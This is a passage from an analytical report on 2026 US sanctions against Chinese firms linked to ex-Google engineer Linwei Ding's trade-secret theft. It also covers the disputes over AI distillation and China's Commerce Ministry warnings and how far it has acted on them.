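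- bank transfers under US jurisdiction
- significant American investment in the firms' shares or debt

The freeze already rules out most of what the other four cover. OFAC's own entries show the firms' property as blocked, although VOA (2026), the US government's broadcaster, describes the list the firms appear on as "non-blocking".

OFAC also issued two general licences, which permit some transactions that the sanctions would otherwise prohibit. General License 1 allows transactions that the Treasury's cyber-related sanctions rules authorize. General License 2 gives people until 19 January 2027 to wind down dealings with four of the five firms, according to EconoTimes's *U.S. Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Over Google Trade-Secret Theft* (2026). It doesn't cover the fifth, Shanghai Zhisuan.

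The State Department had used the act once before, in February 2026, when it sanctioned a Russian, Sergey Zelenyuk, and two companies. It chose the same five penalties for the companies. One of them, Operation Zero, buys and resells tools for breaking into software. Peter Williams, a former manager at a US defence contractor, had sold it eight components stolen from his employer, and a court sentenced him to 87 months in prison. King & Spalding note that the act's Senate sponsors saw China as a primary target, so it was surprising that the first case was Russian.

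### The five firms

IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026) gives the State Department's reason for listing each firm. All five have some connection to Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer.

| Firm | What it is | Why the US listed it |
|---|---|---|
| Shanghai Zhisuan Technology | Start-up that Ding founded in 2023 | Knowingly took part in or benefited from the theft |
| Qiji Chuangtan Beijing Investment Management (MiraclePlus) | Venture capital firm that runs a start-up programme | Gave financial or other support connected to the theft |
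| Beijing Qiji Chuangtan Phase I Venture Capital Center | Fund that MiraclePlus manages | Ownership or control link to MiraclePlus |
| Beijing Qiji Chuangtan Phase II Venture Capital Center | Fund that MiraclePlus manages | Ownership or control link to MiraclePlus |
| Beijing Qiji Chuangtan Zhiyuan Enterprise Management Center | Company that Phase I wholly owns | Ownership or control link to MiraclePlus |

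The reporter in the second reply says that Washington sanctioned all five firms for stealing trade secrets. This overstates the accusation, since the United States accused only Zhisuan of stealing them or benefiting from the theft. Ding isn't on the list, though the act allows sanctions on individuals.

Most of the practical damage probably falls on MiraclePlus, which gives young companies seed money and a chance to pitch to investors. Zhisuan has less to lose because it is a small company whose founder already had a prison sentence. The sanctioned funds hold yuan, and Huxiu's *VC机构奇绩被美国制裁* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, says that MiraclePlus's dollar funds are unrestricted for now. MiraclePlus's dollar investors and partners may still leave to avoid legal trouble.

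### What Linwei Ding took

Ding joined Google in May 2019. The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft*, a press release from January 2026, says that between about May 2022 and April 2023 Ding copied more than two thousand confidential pages to a personal Google Cloud account. The pages described the data centres where Google trains large AI models, including its custom Tensor Processing Unit chips, its graphics processor systems, a specialised network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer.

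During the same months, Ding was planning a career in China. Around June 2022, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of an early-stage Chinese company, and by early 2023 was setting up another and acting as its chief executive. Ding told potential investors that an AI supercomputer could be built by copying and modifying Google's technology. The application to MiraclePlus advertised experience with Google's internal systems, according to IANS, and Ding presented the start-up at a MiraclePlus conference, according to a court order cited by EconoTimes. In December 2023, less than two weeks before leaving Google, Ding downloaded the files to a personal computer.

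Investors heard a pitch that drew on Google's technology, but that doesn't mean they received the files. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* quotes the defence lawyer, Grant Fondo, telling the jury that Ding "never used them, he never transferred them, he never tried to sell them". Fondo also argued that the documents weren't trade secrets. The jury rejected that argument, but it could convict Ding of theft without finding that anyone else had seen the files.

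On 29 January 2026 the jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The espionage counts required proof that he intended the theft to benefit a foreign government or knew that it would. Prosecutors pointed to his application to a government talent plan in Shanghai, in which he promised to help China achieve "computing power infrastructure capabilities that are on par with the international level". On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts for insufficient evidence but upheld the theft counts, Reuters reported in *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

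Chhabria sentenced Ding on 1 September to one day less than twelve months in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Ding must also pay about $189,000 in restitution, plus a fine reported as $25,000 by Business Today (2026) and as $2,500 by Miller (2026) in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. Both sides have appealed. The Justice Department wants the espionage convictions reinstated (ABC News, *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer*, 2026), and Ding is contesting the theft convictions (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

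In its October announcement, which Mr. Sanctions' *October 19, 2026* (2026) summarizes, the State Department was careful to count only the seven theft convictions. It said Ding stole "super intelligence (SI)" technology, using the administration's term for AI. The files concerned ordinary data centre technology, and nobody has suggested that Google had built a machine more intelligent than people.

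### An answer about a whole industry

The second reply's argument seems to be:

1. Chinese AI companies have progressed quickly through long work on basic research, sustained investment, independent innovation and open cooperation.
2. Therefore their progress has nothing to do with trade secret theft.
3. Therefore the sanctions smear Chinese companies, and Washington should correct its mistake.

The first claim is largely true. Chinese developers publish a good deal of their research and release many of their models, so outsiders can check some of the work. But the second claim doesn't follow, because an industry can do plenty of honest research and also benefit from stolen secrets.

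In Ding's case, the second claim is probably true. There is no public sign that Zhisuan contributed anything important to Chinese AI, and a start-up that left so little trace can't explain the progress of DeepSeek or Alibaba. But the sanctions don't depend on theft having driven that progress. Someone may still have stolen trade secrets even if China's leading AI companies owe their success to their own work.

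The ministry's reply therefore doesn't rebut the jury's finding. The spokesperson doesn't mention Ding, Google or the trial, and makes none of the claims that would have answered the charge, such as that the documents were public, that Ding had permission to take them, or that Zhisuan had nothing to do with them. The spokesperson puts the words "stealing trade secrets" in quotation marks, but even the judge who rejected half of the prosecution's case accepted that there was a theft.

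The ministry had reason to hear a wider accusation. After the January verdict, an FBI official said that Ding had stolen the secrets "on behalf of China's government", and a prosecutor said American technological leadership was at risk. Chhabria's ruling undercut the FBI official's claim. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* points out that a commercial recipient in China is not the Chinese government, and that without the espionage counts this is a serious but ordinary theft case.

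A spokesperson could have quoted that ruling, issued two months earlier by an American judge, as evidence that Washington exaggerates. The ministry may have left it out because using it would have meant accepting the other half of the ruling, that Ding is a thief. The drafters may also just have reused earlier language.

### What MiraclePlus knew

The ministry's complaint of unfair treatment is much more persuasive in the case of the investor, MiraclePlus. King & Spalding's summary of the act applies the word "knowingly" to those who steal or benefit, but not to those who provide support. The Huxiu article reads the law the same way and concludes that Washington doesn't have to prove that an investor knew about a theft. On that reading, the sanctions show that the State Department thinks MiraclePlus helped Ding, but not that MiraclePlus knew what it was helping with.

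MiraclePlus's position differs from Operation Zero's. The Russian broker bought the stolen components themselves, so it almost certainly knew what it was getting. MiraclePlus allegedly bought a share in a company whose founder had worked at Google. Engineers are free to use general skills they learned at a former employer, and an investor can't easily tell those skills from knowledge in a stolen file. Ding's promise to replicate Google's infrastructure should have prompted some questions, but an ambitious engineer might make the same boast without having stolen anything.

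The dates make the accusation of support harder to follow. ABC News quotes the State Department as saying that the theft occurred "on or after January 5, 2023", the day the act became law. Ding had been uploading files since about May 2022, so the department must be relying on the last few months of uploads and the download in December 2023. Huxiu found that the Chinese company register dates Shanghai Zhisuan to 17 October 2023, half a year after the uploads stopped. Seed money for the registered company could have helped Ding exploit the files, or perhaps supported the December download, but it is hard to see how the money could have supported the uploads. The reasons that IANS and EconoTimes report don't address this timing.

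Whether MiraclePlus invested at all is also disputed. EconoTimes reports the State Department's claim that MiraclePlus supplied seed capital for an ownership stake. In a statement on 20 October, which TMTPost carried in *奇绩创坛回应被美国制裁* (2026), MiraclePlus said that it had not invested in Shanghai Zhisuan, had received no advance notice of the sanctions, and was seeking their removal. The register supports the denial of investment, since it lists Ding as the only shareholder and the entry has never changed. But the California court file contains an investment agreement between Ding and MiraclePlus for Zhisuan, and Huxiu puts the investment at 5.026 million yuan (roughly $700,000).

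At least two explanations fit these facts. The parties may have signed the agreement but never completed it, which would make MiraclePlus's denial accurate. Or MiraclePlus may have paid the money without registering its shares, in which case the denial is misleading at best. Bank records would show whether it paid. If it did not, the State Department would have only the fact that MiraclePlus let Ding present the company at a pitching event, which seems a weak basis for freezing a firm's property.

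MiraclePlus wasn't a party to Ding's trial, so the jury never considered what the firm knew. Governments rarely warn the target of an asset freeze, because the target could move its money. Because there is no hearing beforehand, the reasons governments publish afterwards matter more, and the ministry could have demanded them.

### Why distillation is a different accusation

DeepSeek isn't among the five firms and had no part in the Ding case. US officials and companies accuse it of distillation, in which a developer asks a strong model many questions, collects the answers, and trains another model to give similar ones. If the answers include the steps of a solution, the second model can also learn some of the method. Companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller versions that cost less to run. In January 2025, DeepSeek trained several small models this way on about 800,000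 examples prepared with R1.

A company that distils a rival's model sees the answers, which the rival sends to any customer, but not the model's parameters, the training code or the chip designs. It therefore doesn't get what Ding took from Google. The usual complaint about distillation is that the customer broke the terms of service, since the big American developers forbid using outputs to build competing models.

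It's doubtful that this counts as trade secret theft. The owner of a trade secret must take reasonable steps to protect it, and American law allows others to discover it by reverse engineering. But the law treats misrepresentation as improper, so a company that lied to get access would be in a weaker position. Ding's conviction doesn't help settle the question, because he was an employee who copied internal documents.

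American officials have also blurred this difference. In July Michael Kratsios, a White House technology official, described covert distillation as "aimed at stealing proprietary U.S. technology". "Stealing" makes two separate legal questions sound like one, though it may be a fair word in ordinary speech for taking something against the owner's wishes.

### The replies of July and September

The Commerce Ministry had answered the distillation charge twice before October. Moonshot AI, a Beijing developer, released its model Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Six days later Kratsios wrote that "we have information" that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's model Fable to develop K3. The same day, Bessent said he was considering putting Moonshot on a trade blacklist, according to TVB News' *Chinese embassy refutes US claim Moonshot steals from Anthropic model* (2026).

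China's Ministry of Commerce responded on 27 July. In the official English text, *MOFCOM Spokesperson’s Remarks on the U.S. Announcement of Plans to Investigate*, the spokesperson says the accusations "lack factual basis", have no legal grounding and amount to "AI hegemonism". As evidence, the spokesperson says Chinese models come out very soon after leading American ones and are ahead in some abilities. The spokesperson adds that many American companies have distilled Chinese models, and that nearly 200 American start-ups asked Washington not to cut off their access to Chinese open models.

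A short gap between release dates doesn't rule out distillation, because a developer can train on another model's answers late in its own project or use an earlier version of the rival's model. Being ahead in some areas is better evidence of original work, since a model that only imitates another will rarely overtake it, but a company can both do original research and distil. The start-ups' appeal is evidence that Americans want Chinese models, and has no bearing on how Moonshot made K3.

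CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, a translation with commentary from a Georgetown University research centre, notes that the ministry flatly rejects the charge of distillation while arguing that distillation is widespread in both countries. These positions are compatible, since someone can deny doing something and also argue that it isn't a crime. But the ministry's insistence that the practice is widespread makes it harder to believe that Chinese companies don't do it.

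In the July reply, the spokesperson also credits China's progress to basic research, self-reliance and open cooperation, in almost the same words as the second reply. This was relevant in July because Kratsios had claimed that a Chinese model got some of its ability from an American one, and an account of where the ability really came from addresses that claim. By October the ministry was using the same account to answer a charge about files that one engineer had taken from Google.

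The ministry's reply of 9 September is longer and more careful. It came a day after the three US agencies' advisory, which called the distillation "industrial-scale" and advised American companies on how to defend against it. Sinocism (2026), a newsletter on Chinese politics, published the Chinese text with a translation. The spokesperson now says that claims of "industrial-scale" distillation have no basis in fact or law, which does not rule out distillation on a smaller scale. The spokesperson also calls distillation a "neutral technical method" that developers everywhere use and that helps poorer countries catch up.

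The spokesperson then accuses Washington of double standards, saying that Chinese open models are available to American companies, which have disclosed in their own reports that they distilled them extensively. There is good evidence for this. Nvidia, for instance, has said that it trained its Llama-Nemotron reasoning models partly on answers from DeepSeek's R1. But DeepSeek released R1 under a licence that allows distillation, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI forbid it for their models, so the two cases differ even if the technique is the same.

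The dispute is therefore about whether a developer is entitled to forbid it. The ministry addresses this in what may be the best passage of its reply. It says some American companies abuse a dominant position by putting unfair terms, such as broad geographic restrictions, in their user agreements, and that the advisory seems meant to endorse those terms. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) omits this passage, so English readers got the general charge of monopoly without its most specific support.

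Contracts that stop customers from competing can be unfair, and courts sometimes refuse to enforce them, but the ministry would need to show that these contracts are unfair. It could also have argued, but didn't, that American developers trained their models on many books and web pages without asking the authors. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case over pirated books. This doesn't make distillation lawful, but it makes it awkward for those companies to say that nobody may learn from their output without permission.

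Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) makes the ministry's case at greater length. It describes an American campaign that began early in the year with complaints from leading AI companies and grew from April to include a White House memorandum, bills in both houses of Congress, and an arrangement between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to coordinate against distillation. People worried about monopoly have some reason to scrutinize an agreement among three large competitors on how to treat their customers, although companies in many industries share information about security threats.

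### What evidence supports the distillation charge

Kratsios asserts in his post that the government has information, but doesn't say what it is. OpenAI and Anthropic have been more specific. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had seen signs of DeepSeek distilling OpenAI's models. In February 2026 Anthropic attributed more than 150,000 exchanges with its Claude models to DeepSeek, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot and more than 13 million to MiniMax, another Chinese developer.

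If these figures are right, DeepSeek was by far the smallest user of the three. Its 150,000 exchanges are about a fifth of the number of examples it used to train its small models on R1. That could noticeably improve a particular skill, but it couldn't account for everything a leading model can do. "Industrial-scale" therefore seems to describe Anthropic's allegations about MiniMax better than its allegations about DeepSeek.

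Anthropic competes with all three companies, and outsiders can't check its figures because the records are its own. It is also one of the few parties that could know, since a model's provider sees the requests it receives. Other evidence is easier to find but less reliable. Early users of DeepSeek's V3 noticed that it sometimes called itself ChatGPT, but a model can learn to do that from the many ChatGPT answers people have posted online.

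DeepSeek's researchers gave this explanation themselves in material published with their 2025 *Nature* article on R1. They said the web pages used to train the underlying model contained many answers from OpenAI's models, and that they had not deliberately distilled those models. Their statement covers V3 and R1, which came out more than a year before Anthropic's report, so both accounts could be true. The ministry never cites their statement. In July and September the spokesperson defended Chinese AI companies in general and, as in October, offered no facts about DeepSeek.

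## What "all necessary measures" commits China to

The Commerce Ministry closed each of its replies of 20 October with a warning. In the first, on the DHS order, the spokesperson said China would watch developments closely and take "all necessary measures" (一切必要措施) against any act that substantively harmed its interests. In the second, on the trade-secret sanctions, the spokesperson urged Washington to correct its mistake soon and said China would otherwise take "necessary measures" (必要措施).

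Xinhua published the Chinese text of the DeepSeek warning, and 华尔街见闻 published the Chinese text of the sanctions warning. Only the DeepSeek warning includes the word "all". In it, the spokesperson promises to protect China's "own" rights, while the sanctions warning refers to the rights of Chinese companies. Both differences make the DeepSeek warning sound graver, but the sanctions warning puts more pressure on Washington because of what triggers it.

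### A threshold and a demand

The DeepSeek warning threatens a response if a threshold is crossed, while the sanctions warning threatens one unless the other side meets a demand. A government that ignores the sanctions warning can therefore expect a response, even if it takes no further action. Ignoring the DeepSeek warning has no consequence until the threshold is crossed. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling called these kinds of threat compellence and deterrence, respectively, and argued that compellence is usually harder, partly because the other side has to give way openly.

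Washington can therefore heed the DeepSeek warning by going no further, but would have to lift the sanctions to heed the other one. The DeepSeek reply contains demands, and in one respect they are more urgent, since the spokesperson wants the mistake corrected "immediately" and not just soon. But the spokesperson does not follow them with "otherwise" and a threat. The warning comes only after the spokesperson expresses hope that both sides will use the AI dialogue mechanism, and it covers "any" harmful act, not specifically a refusal to revoke the order.

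Neither warning commits China to much. The spokesperson names no measure or date, and the ministry decides for itself what counts as substantive harm or a correction. If China never responds to the DHS order, nobody will be able to show that it broke its word. The sanctions warning is harder to defend. The ministry was still complaining about the sanctions on 1 December, so Washington has refused to correct them "soon" in any ordinary sense of the word, but China has not publicly responded.

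### Does the DHS order cross the threshold?

The ministry's own wording suggests that the order may already have crossed the threshold when the ministry published the warning. In the same reply, the spokesperson says that the order "seriously harms" (严重损害) the lawful rights of Chinese companies, which would meet the threshold if serious harm to Chinese companies counts as substantive harm to China's interests.

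The ministry has treated the two as equivalent before. In June it restricted dozens of American companies. A 25 June headline in 第一财经, a Chinese business news outlet, gives its explanation that US conduct had seriously harmed Chinese companies' rights and that China had no choice but to take countermeasures. The phrase for serious harm is the same as in October.

There are better reasons to think the order falls short of the threshold. "Serious" can describe how wrong an act is, while "substantive" (实质性) suggests measurable damage, and there seems to be little of that. *Beijing Hits Back After U.S. Orders Federal Agencies to Ban Chinese AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that the order applies to 102 agencies and that no public disclosure shows any of them running DeepSeek's models in their systems beforehand. Even the experts in Zhang's article doubted the order would do much to slow the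 spread of Chinese models. The ministry also promised to watch developments, which it would hardly need to do if it thought the order had already met the threshold.

The ministry was most likely protesting the order and warning the US not to go further. Publishing DeepSeek's withheld Entity List entry would probably count as going further, and so might a rule that stopped private American companies from using DeepSeek's models.

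### The measures China has available

China can choose from at least five kinds of measure. The recent uses in the table come from the law firm Arnold & Porter's *China Imposes Export Control and Government Procurement Restrictions on Designated U.S. Companies* (2026), China Daily's *Measures unveiled to counter US curbs* (2026) and Xinhua's *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026).

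| Tool | Legal basis | Recent use |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Export Control Law (2020) and dual-use regulations (2024) | June 2026: no dual-use exports to 10 US companies. August 2026: case-by-case review of drone exports to the US |
| Unreliable entity list | 2020 provisions on the list; Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law | April 2025: no China trade or new investment for 11 US entities. Now suspended |
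| Countermeasure list | Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law (2021) | August 2026: no dealings with anyone in China for six US entities |
| Procurement bans | Probably the Government Procurement Law | June 2026: no government purchases of products made by 46 US entities |
| Security reviews | Cybersecurity Review Measures (2022), for critical infrastructure | May 2023: Micron. August 2026: imported printers and copiers, though China Daily does not name the law |

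The first reply's wording is closest to that of the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, which allows countermeasures when a foreign state contains or suppresses China, takes "discriminatory restrictive measures" (歧视性限制措施) against its citizens or organizations, and interferes in its internal affairs. The spokesperson uses that phrase twice about the DHS order and also accuses Washington of suppression and containment. But the spokesperson doesn't allege interference in internal affairs, and Chinese officials use these terms so often that the overlap may be coincidental.

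China often answers a restriction with one of the same kind. In June it imposed a procurement ban in response to a Pentagon list that limits defence contracts. In August, after American measures against Chinese drones and testing laboratories, it tightened drone exports and suspended follow-up factory inspections by US certification agencies. In July 2025 it restricted public purchases of European medical devices within weeks of a similar EU measure against Chinese suppliers.

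The equivalent response to the DHS order would be to ban American AI from Chinese government offices. This would cost American companies almost nothing, because those offices can hardly buy their services now. To hurt the US, China would have to retaliate in another field, such as minerals or aircraft, which would look like an escalation. That may be partly why Beijing has not acted on its warning.

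China has also added to these tools during the truce. Before the Beijing summit in May, OdishaBytes' *Beijing Retaliates Against US Curbs; Forces AI Chip Swap, Bars US-Israel Software* described a ban on American and Israeli software as part of a wider effort to build economic leverage. Joe Mazur, an analyst at the Beijing consultancy Trivium China, explained the thinking behind it as "if you want peace, prepare for war".

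### June 2026: nine days from warning to action

The closest precedent began on 8 June 2026, when the Pentagon added Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and other companies to its list of "Chinese military companies". As Arnold & Porter explain, the Pentagon can't contract directly with listed companies, and from 30 June 2027 it won't be able to buy goods or services that they produce. Like the DeepSeek order, the listing mainly restricts what one part of the US government may buy.

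The Commerce Ministry issued its warning on 13 June. In Xinhua's English text, the ministry accuses Washington of ignoring the leaders' consensus, disregarding the overall trade relationship, stretching the concept of national security and abusing state power to suppress Chinese companies. October's first reply repeats all four accusations in the same order, with only small changes, but ends differently. In June the spokesperson ended by telling Washington to revoke the measures or face "resolute and strong countermeasures", and said the US would bear all the consequences. Bloomberg Law's *China Rebukes US Over 'Military' Labeling of Its Top Firms* (2026) translates the threat as "resolute and forceful".

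The June warning was therefore a demand, in harsher words than either October reply. It came five days after the American action, while the October replies each came within about a day. The ministry may have spent the extra time deciding what it was prepared to do, though that is a guess.

On 22 June China restricted 56 American entities. The Commerce Ministry banned exports of dual-use goods to ten companies, including the drone makers Red Cat and Teal and the rare earth producers MP Materials and USA Rare Earth. The ban also applies to people in third countries who might pass Chinese goods on to them. Exporters can apply for exceptions. The Finance Ministry separately barred government bodies from buying the products of 46 entities, mostly defence contractors such as units of Lockheed Martin. It exempted US-funded companies operating in China.

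The official announcements said little about retaliation. The Commerce Ministry's notice gave national security and non-proliferation as its reasons, according to Xinhua's *China adds 10 US entities to export control list* (2026). The ministry's spokesperson linked the listings to the Pentagon's list, in a comment in Global Times' *China adds 10 US entities to export control list* (2026). The Finance Ministry gave no reason for its ban, as NPR's *China hits back at U.S. sanctions restricting its exports* (2026) notes. China could therefore retaliate over DeepSeek without saying so, leaving outsiders to infer the connection from the timing.

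The measures were also milder than one might expect from the number 56. Arnold & Porter notes that they fell mainly on defence companies, which already did very little business with China, and on rare earth producers that were trying to end their reliance on Chinese supplies. China left American consumer technology companies alone, although the Pentagon had just listed several Chinese ones. The firm suggests that Beijing wanted to avoid a significant escalation.

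At June's pace, China would have responded to the October actions by 29 October, but it did not. The American action in June was larger, since it hit three of China's biggest technology companies, while the DHS order named one privately owned developer with few known federal customers. The timing also differed, because in late October China had not yet implemented the truce extension agreed in September, and Xi was about to host Trump in Shenzhen.

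### Warnings that led to nothing

The June case is unusual among the ministry's warnings of 2026:

| Warning | What would trigger a response | What the ministry promised | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 June, on the Pentagon's list | US does not revoke the measures | "Resolute and strong countermeasures" | Restrictions on 56 US entities nine days later |
| 27 July, on threats to punish distillation | US goes ahead | "All necessary measures" | Depends on later US steps |
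| 5 August, on telecoms and other curbs | US insists on new restrictions | More countermeasures | No further package known, despite new US restrictions |
| 9 September, on the distillation advisory | US suppresses AI companies on this pretext | "Resolute countermeasures" | Depends on later US steps |
| 20 October, on the DHS order | Substantive harm to China's interests | "All necessary measures" | Nothing known by early December |
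| 20 October, on the trade-secret sanctions | US does not correct its mistake soon | "Necessary measures" | Nothing known by early December |
| 17 November, on a new chip rule | US persists | "Countermeasures" | Nothing known by early December |

The July wording comes from a summary on the finance portal 中财网, and Reuters' *China accuses US of 'AI hegemonism', threatens countermeasures over potential probes* (2026) confirms that the ministry was responding to penalties US officials had only threatened. AP (2026) quotes the September warning. Neither warning can count as an empty threat unless Washington took the step the ministry had described, and an advisory to American companies falls short of sanctions.

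The August warning failed more clearly. China Daily reports that the ministry called that month's package "overall restrained" when announcing it, and said more would follow if the United States insisted on new restrictions against Chinese entities. The United States then imposed such restrictions with the trade-secret sanctions in October and the chip rule in November.

In an earlier case, China took years to act on a threat. In May 2019, two weeks after Washington put the telecoms company Huawei on the Entity List, the Commerce Ministry announced that it would create an unreliable entity list for foreign companies that harmed Chinese ones. It published the rules in September 2020 but named no company until February 2023, which left American technology companies wondering for almost four years whether they would be listed. The first companies it named were Lockheed Martin and a Raytheon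 subsidiary, over arms sales to Taiwan.

The wording alone is a poor guide to whether China will act. China used the phrase "all necessary measures" in July and October, and its use of "countermeasures" was followed by action in June but not in November. June stands out because China combined a demand with strong language and a statement that Washington would bear the consequences, but one case isn't enough to establish a rule.

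Academic research on Chinese threats mostly concerns military disputes. Paul Godwin and Alice Miller (2013), in *China's Forbearance Has Limits*, studied Beijing's statements before its past uses of force and found that its warnings had become more severe and had come from higher-ranking sources. If trade disputes follow that pattern, a statement from an unnamed ministry spokesperson is a low-level warning. Jessica Chen Weiss and Allan Dafoe (2019), in *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises*, ran survey experiments in China about territorial disputes. Respondents disapproved when their government explicitly threatened force and then did nothing, but they approved of vague threats even when these turned out to be empty. This gives Beijing a good reason to write "necessary measures" without specifying them, though the public may care less about a software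 company than about territory.

### The draft export controls of 16 October

On 16 October, 华尔街见闻 reported that the Commerce Ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology had proposed banning or restricting exports of 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and solar power. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), 23 of them concern AI, including certain models, agents and computing clusters. Some coverage linked the proposal to the DHS order, but DHS didn't disclose the order until three days after the report. Mullin had signed it in July, so Chinese officials might have learned of it privately, but there is no evidence that they did. Restricting 40 technologies in three industries would also be a strange response to a purchasing rule for one AI company.

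The draft's contents are even less consistent with retaliation. AsiaOne reports that the draft would require a Chinese company to get permission before deploying a restricted model abroad, but wouldn't cover foreigners who use a model through a website, an app or a programming interface. It also exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or papers. An American business could therefore keep using DeepSeek's published models and its website. Even without those exemptions, withholding Chinese AI from the United States would do little to punish the US government, because it had just decided to stop using some of that AI.

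The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. Another likely aim is to keep control of technology that China now considers valuable. The draft is part of a long-standing catalogue of technologies whose export China bans or restricts. China can use the catalogue as leverage. It added recommendation algorithms in August 2020, while Washington was pressing TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app's American business. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect. China could still use a final list as a bargaining tool, whatever the drafters intended in October.

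### From late October to early December

No Chinese countermeasure tied to the DHS order or the trade-secret sanctions had become public by early December. China's known steps towards the United States in those weeks were mostly conciliatory.

On 9 November, three weeks after warning of "all necessary measures", the Commerce Ministry extended its suspension of the April 2025 measures against 11 American entities on the unreliable entity list. The extension runs for two months from 10 November. In Xinhua's text, the spokesperson said it carried out what negotiators had agreed in the eighth round of trade talks in September. The ministry therefore held back one of the countermeasures it could most readily have used.

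On 16 November the US Commerce Department took a step that mattered much more to Chinese AI than the DHS order. It issued rules to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced Nvidia chips in data centres abroad, which had been legal. *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that exporters also need a licence to send the most advanced chips to Brazil and four South-East Asian countries, including Singapore. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that rented capacity abroad would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing by the end of 2027. Alibaba warned that the rules could affect some of its plans for overseas data centres, according to *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (Chan, 2026).

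The US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors were the American action that autumn most likely to have done substantive harm to China's interests. The Commerce Ministry replied on 17 November that the rules departed from the leaders' consensus, and that China would take countermeasures "should the US side insist on going its own way" (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). Like the first reply, this one combined a warning with a call to settle differences through consultation. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen two days later, and Ng reports that the disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved.

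A week after that warning, China again held back from retaliating. On 24 November it extended its suspension of a ban on selling the United States dual-use items related to gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). The suspension was due to end on 27 November and now lasts until 27 January 2027. China had imposed the ban in December 2024 in response to earlier American chip controls, so letting the suspension lapse would have been a fitting answer to the new ones. Shortly after the announcement, a subsidiary of China Southern Airlines agreed to buy 50 Boeing jets.

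The ministry's most revealing later statement came on 1 December, in answer to an American advisory on the risks of doing business in China. Three US agencies had issued the advisory, and DHS was one of them. In the text from Xinhua, the spokesperson lists American measures since the Busan meeting:

- more than 20 measures by the Federal Communications Commission
- the rules on chips and remote computing
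- the trade-secret sanctions on an AI start-up and its investors
- proposed rules on American investment abroad
- repeated blacklistings of Chinese companies

The spokesperson's list leaves out the DHS order. Six weeks earlier the ministry had called the order a "typical" abuse, so its absence from a reply to an advisory that DHS had helped issue suggests that the order had become a minor grievance. But the list is short, and the spokesperson does mention market access in general terms, which could include government purchasing.

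China's treatment of the trade-secret sanctions had changed in the opposite direction. The second reply had not mentioned the leaders' consensus, but on 1 December the spokesperson included the sanctions among measures that depart from it (背离). The ministry seems to have widened the consensus later to cover them, since nothing in the published record of the presidents' meetings deals with stolen trade secrets. The spokesperson said that the Treasury had acted without any factual basis, which ignores Ding's conviction. The spokesperson also urged Washington to stop imposing unilateral restrictions, but this time did not use the word "otherwise" or make any threat.

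### How analysts explain the restraint

The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026) gives the fullest set of explanations for why China would delay retaliating. It is about the chip rules, so it applies to the DeepSeek order only by extension. But if China was prepared to wait when a third of its future computing power was at stake, it had little reason to hurry over the removal of some software from federal agencies.

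Zhou Mi, the researcher linked to the Commerce Ministry who had criticized the DeepSeek ban in October, said that China was "having some patience" while Washington decided what it wanted, and that different American agencies had "different practices". Distinguishing between agencies lets Beijing blame one of them for a restriction without accusing Trump of breaking his word. Zhou added that China's response would depend on how American actions affected its interests, especially those of its companies, which restates the threshold in the first reply.

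Zhao Minghao of Fudan University thinks Beijing is keeping the AI dispute separate from the trade truce, while retaining a "re-escalation switch" in case the next American chip measure goes further. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official now at Georgetown University, suspects China announced the minerals extension early as a message to Trump, who had just lobbied Nvidia to bring back Jensen Huang, a prominent supporter of chip sales to China, as chief executive. The Straits Times found no evidence that the two events were connected. It also suggests that a leadership congress in 2027 gives Xi a reason to want quiet relations with Washington.

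These explanations are compatible, and under all of them China's restraint depends on circumstances that could change. The June and August measures help test them, because both came during the same truce and neither ended it. China can evidently retaliate and keep the truce, so its silence over DeepSeek is probably partly due to how little the DHS order harmed it.

Beijing will have several chances to change course in January. The tariff relief, the pause on rare earth controls and the suspension for the 11 listed American entities all expire around the 10th, and the minerals suspension ends on the 27th. Washington also expects to finish an investigation into Chinese manufacturing overcapacity by the end of 2026, and that investigation could lead to new tariffs. If China then let one of its suspensions lapse, it might cite DeepSeek among its reasons, but the tariffs or the chip rules would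 be a more likely cause.
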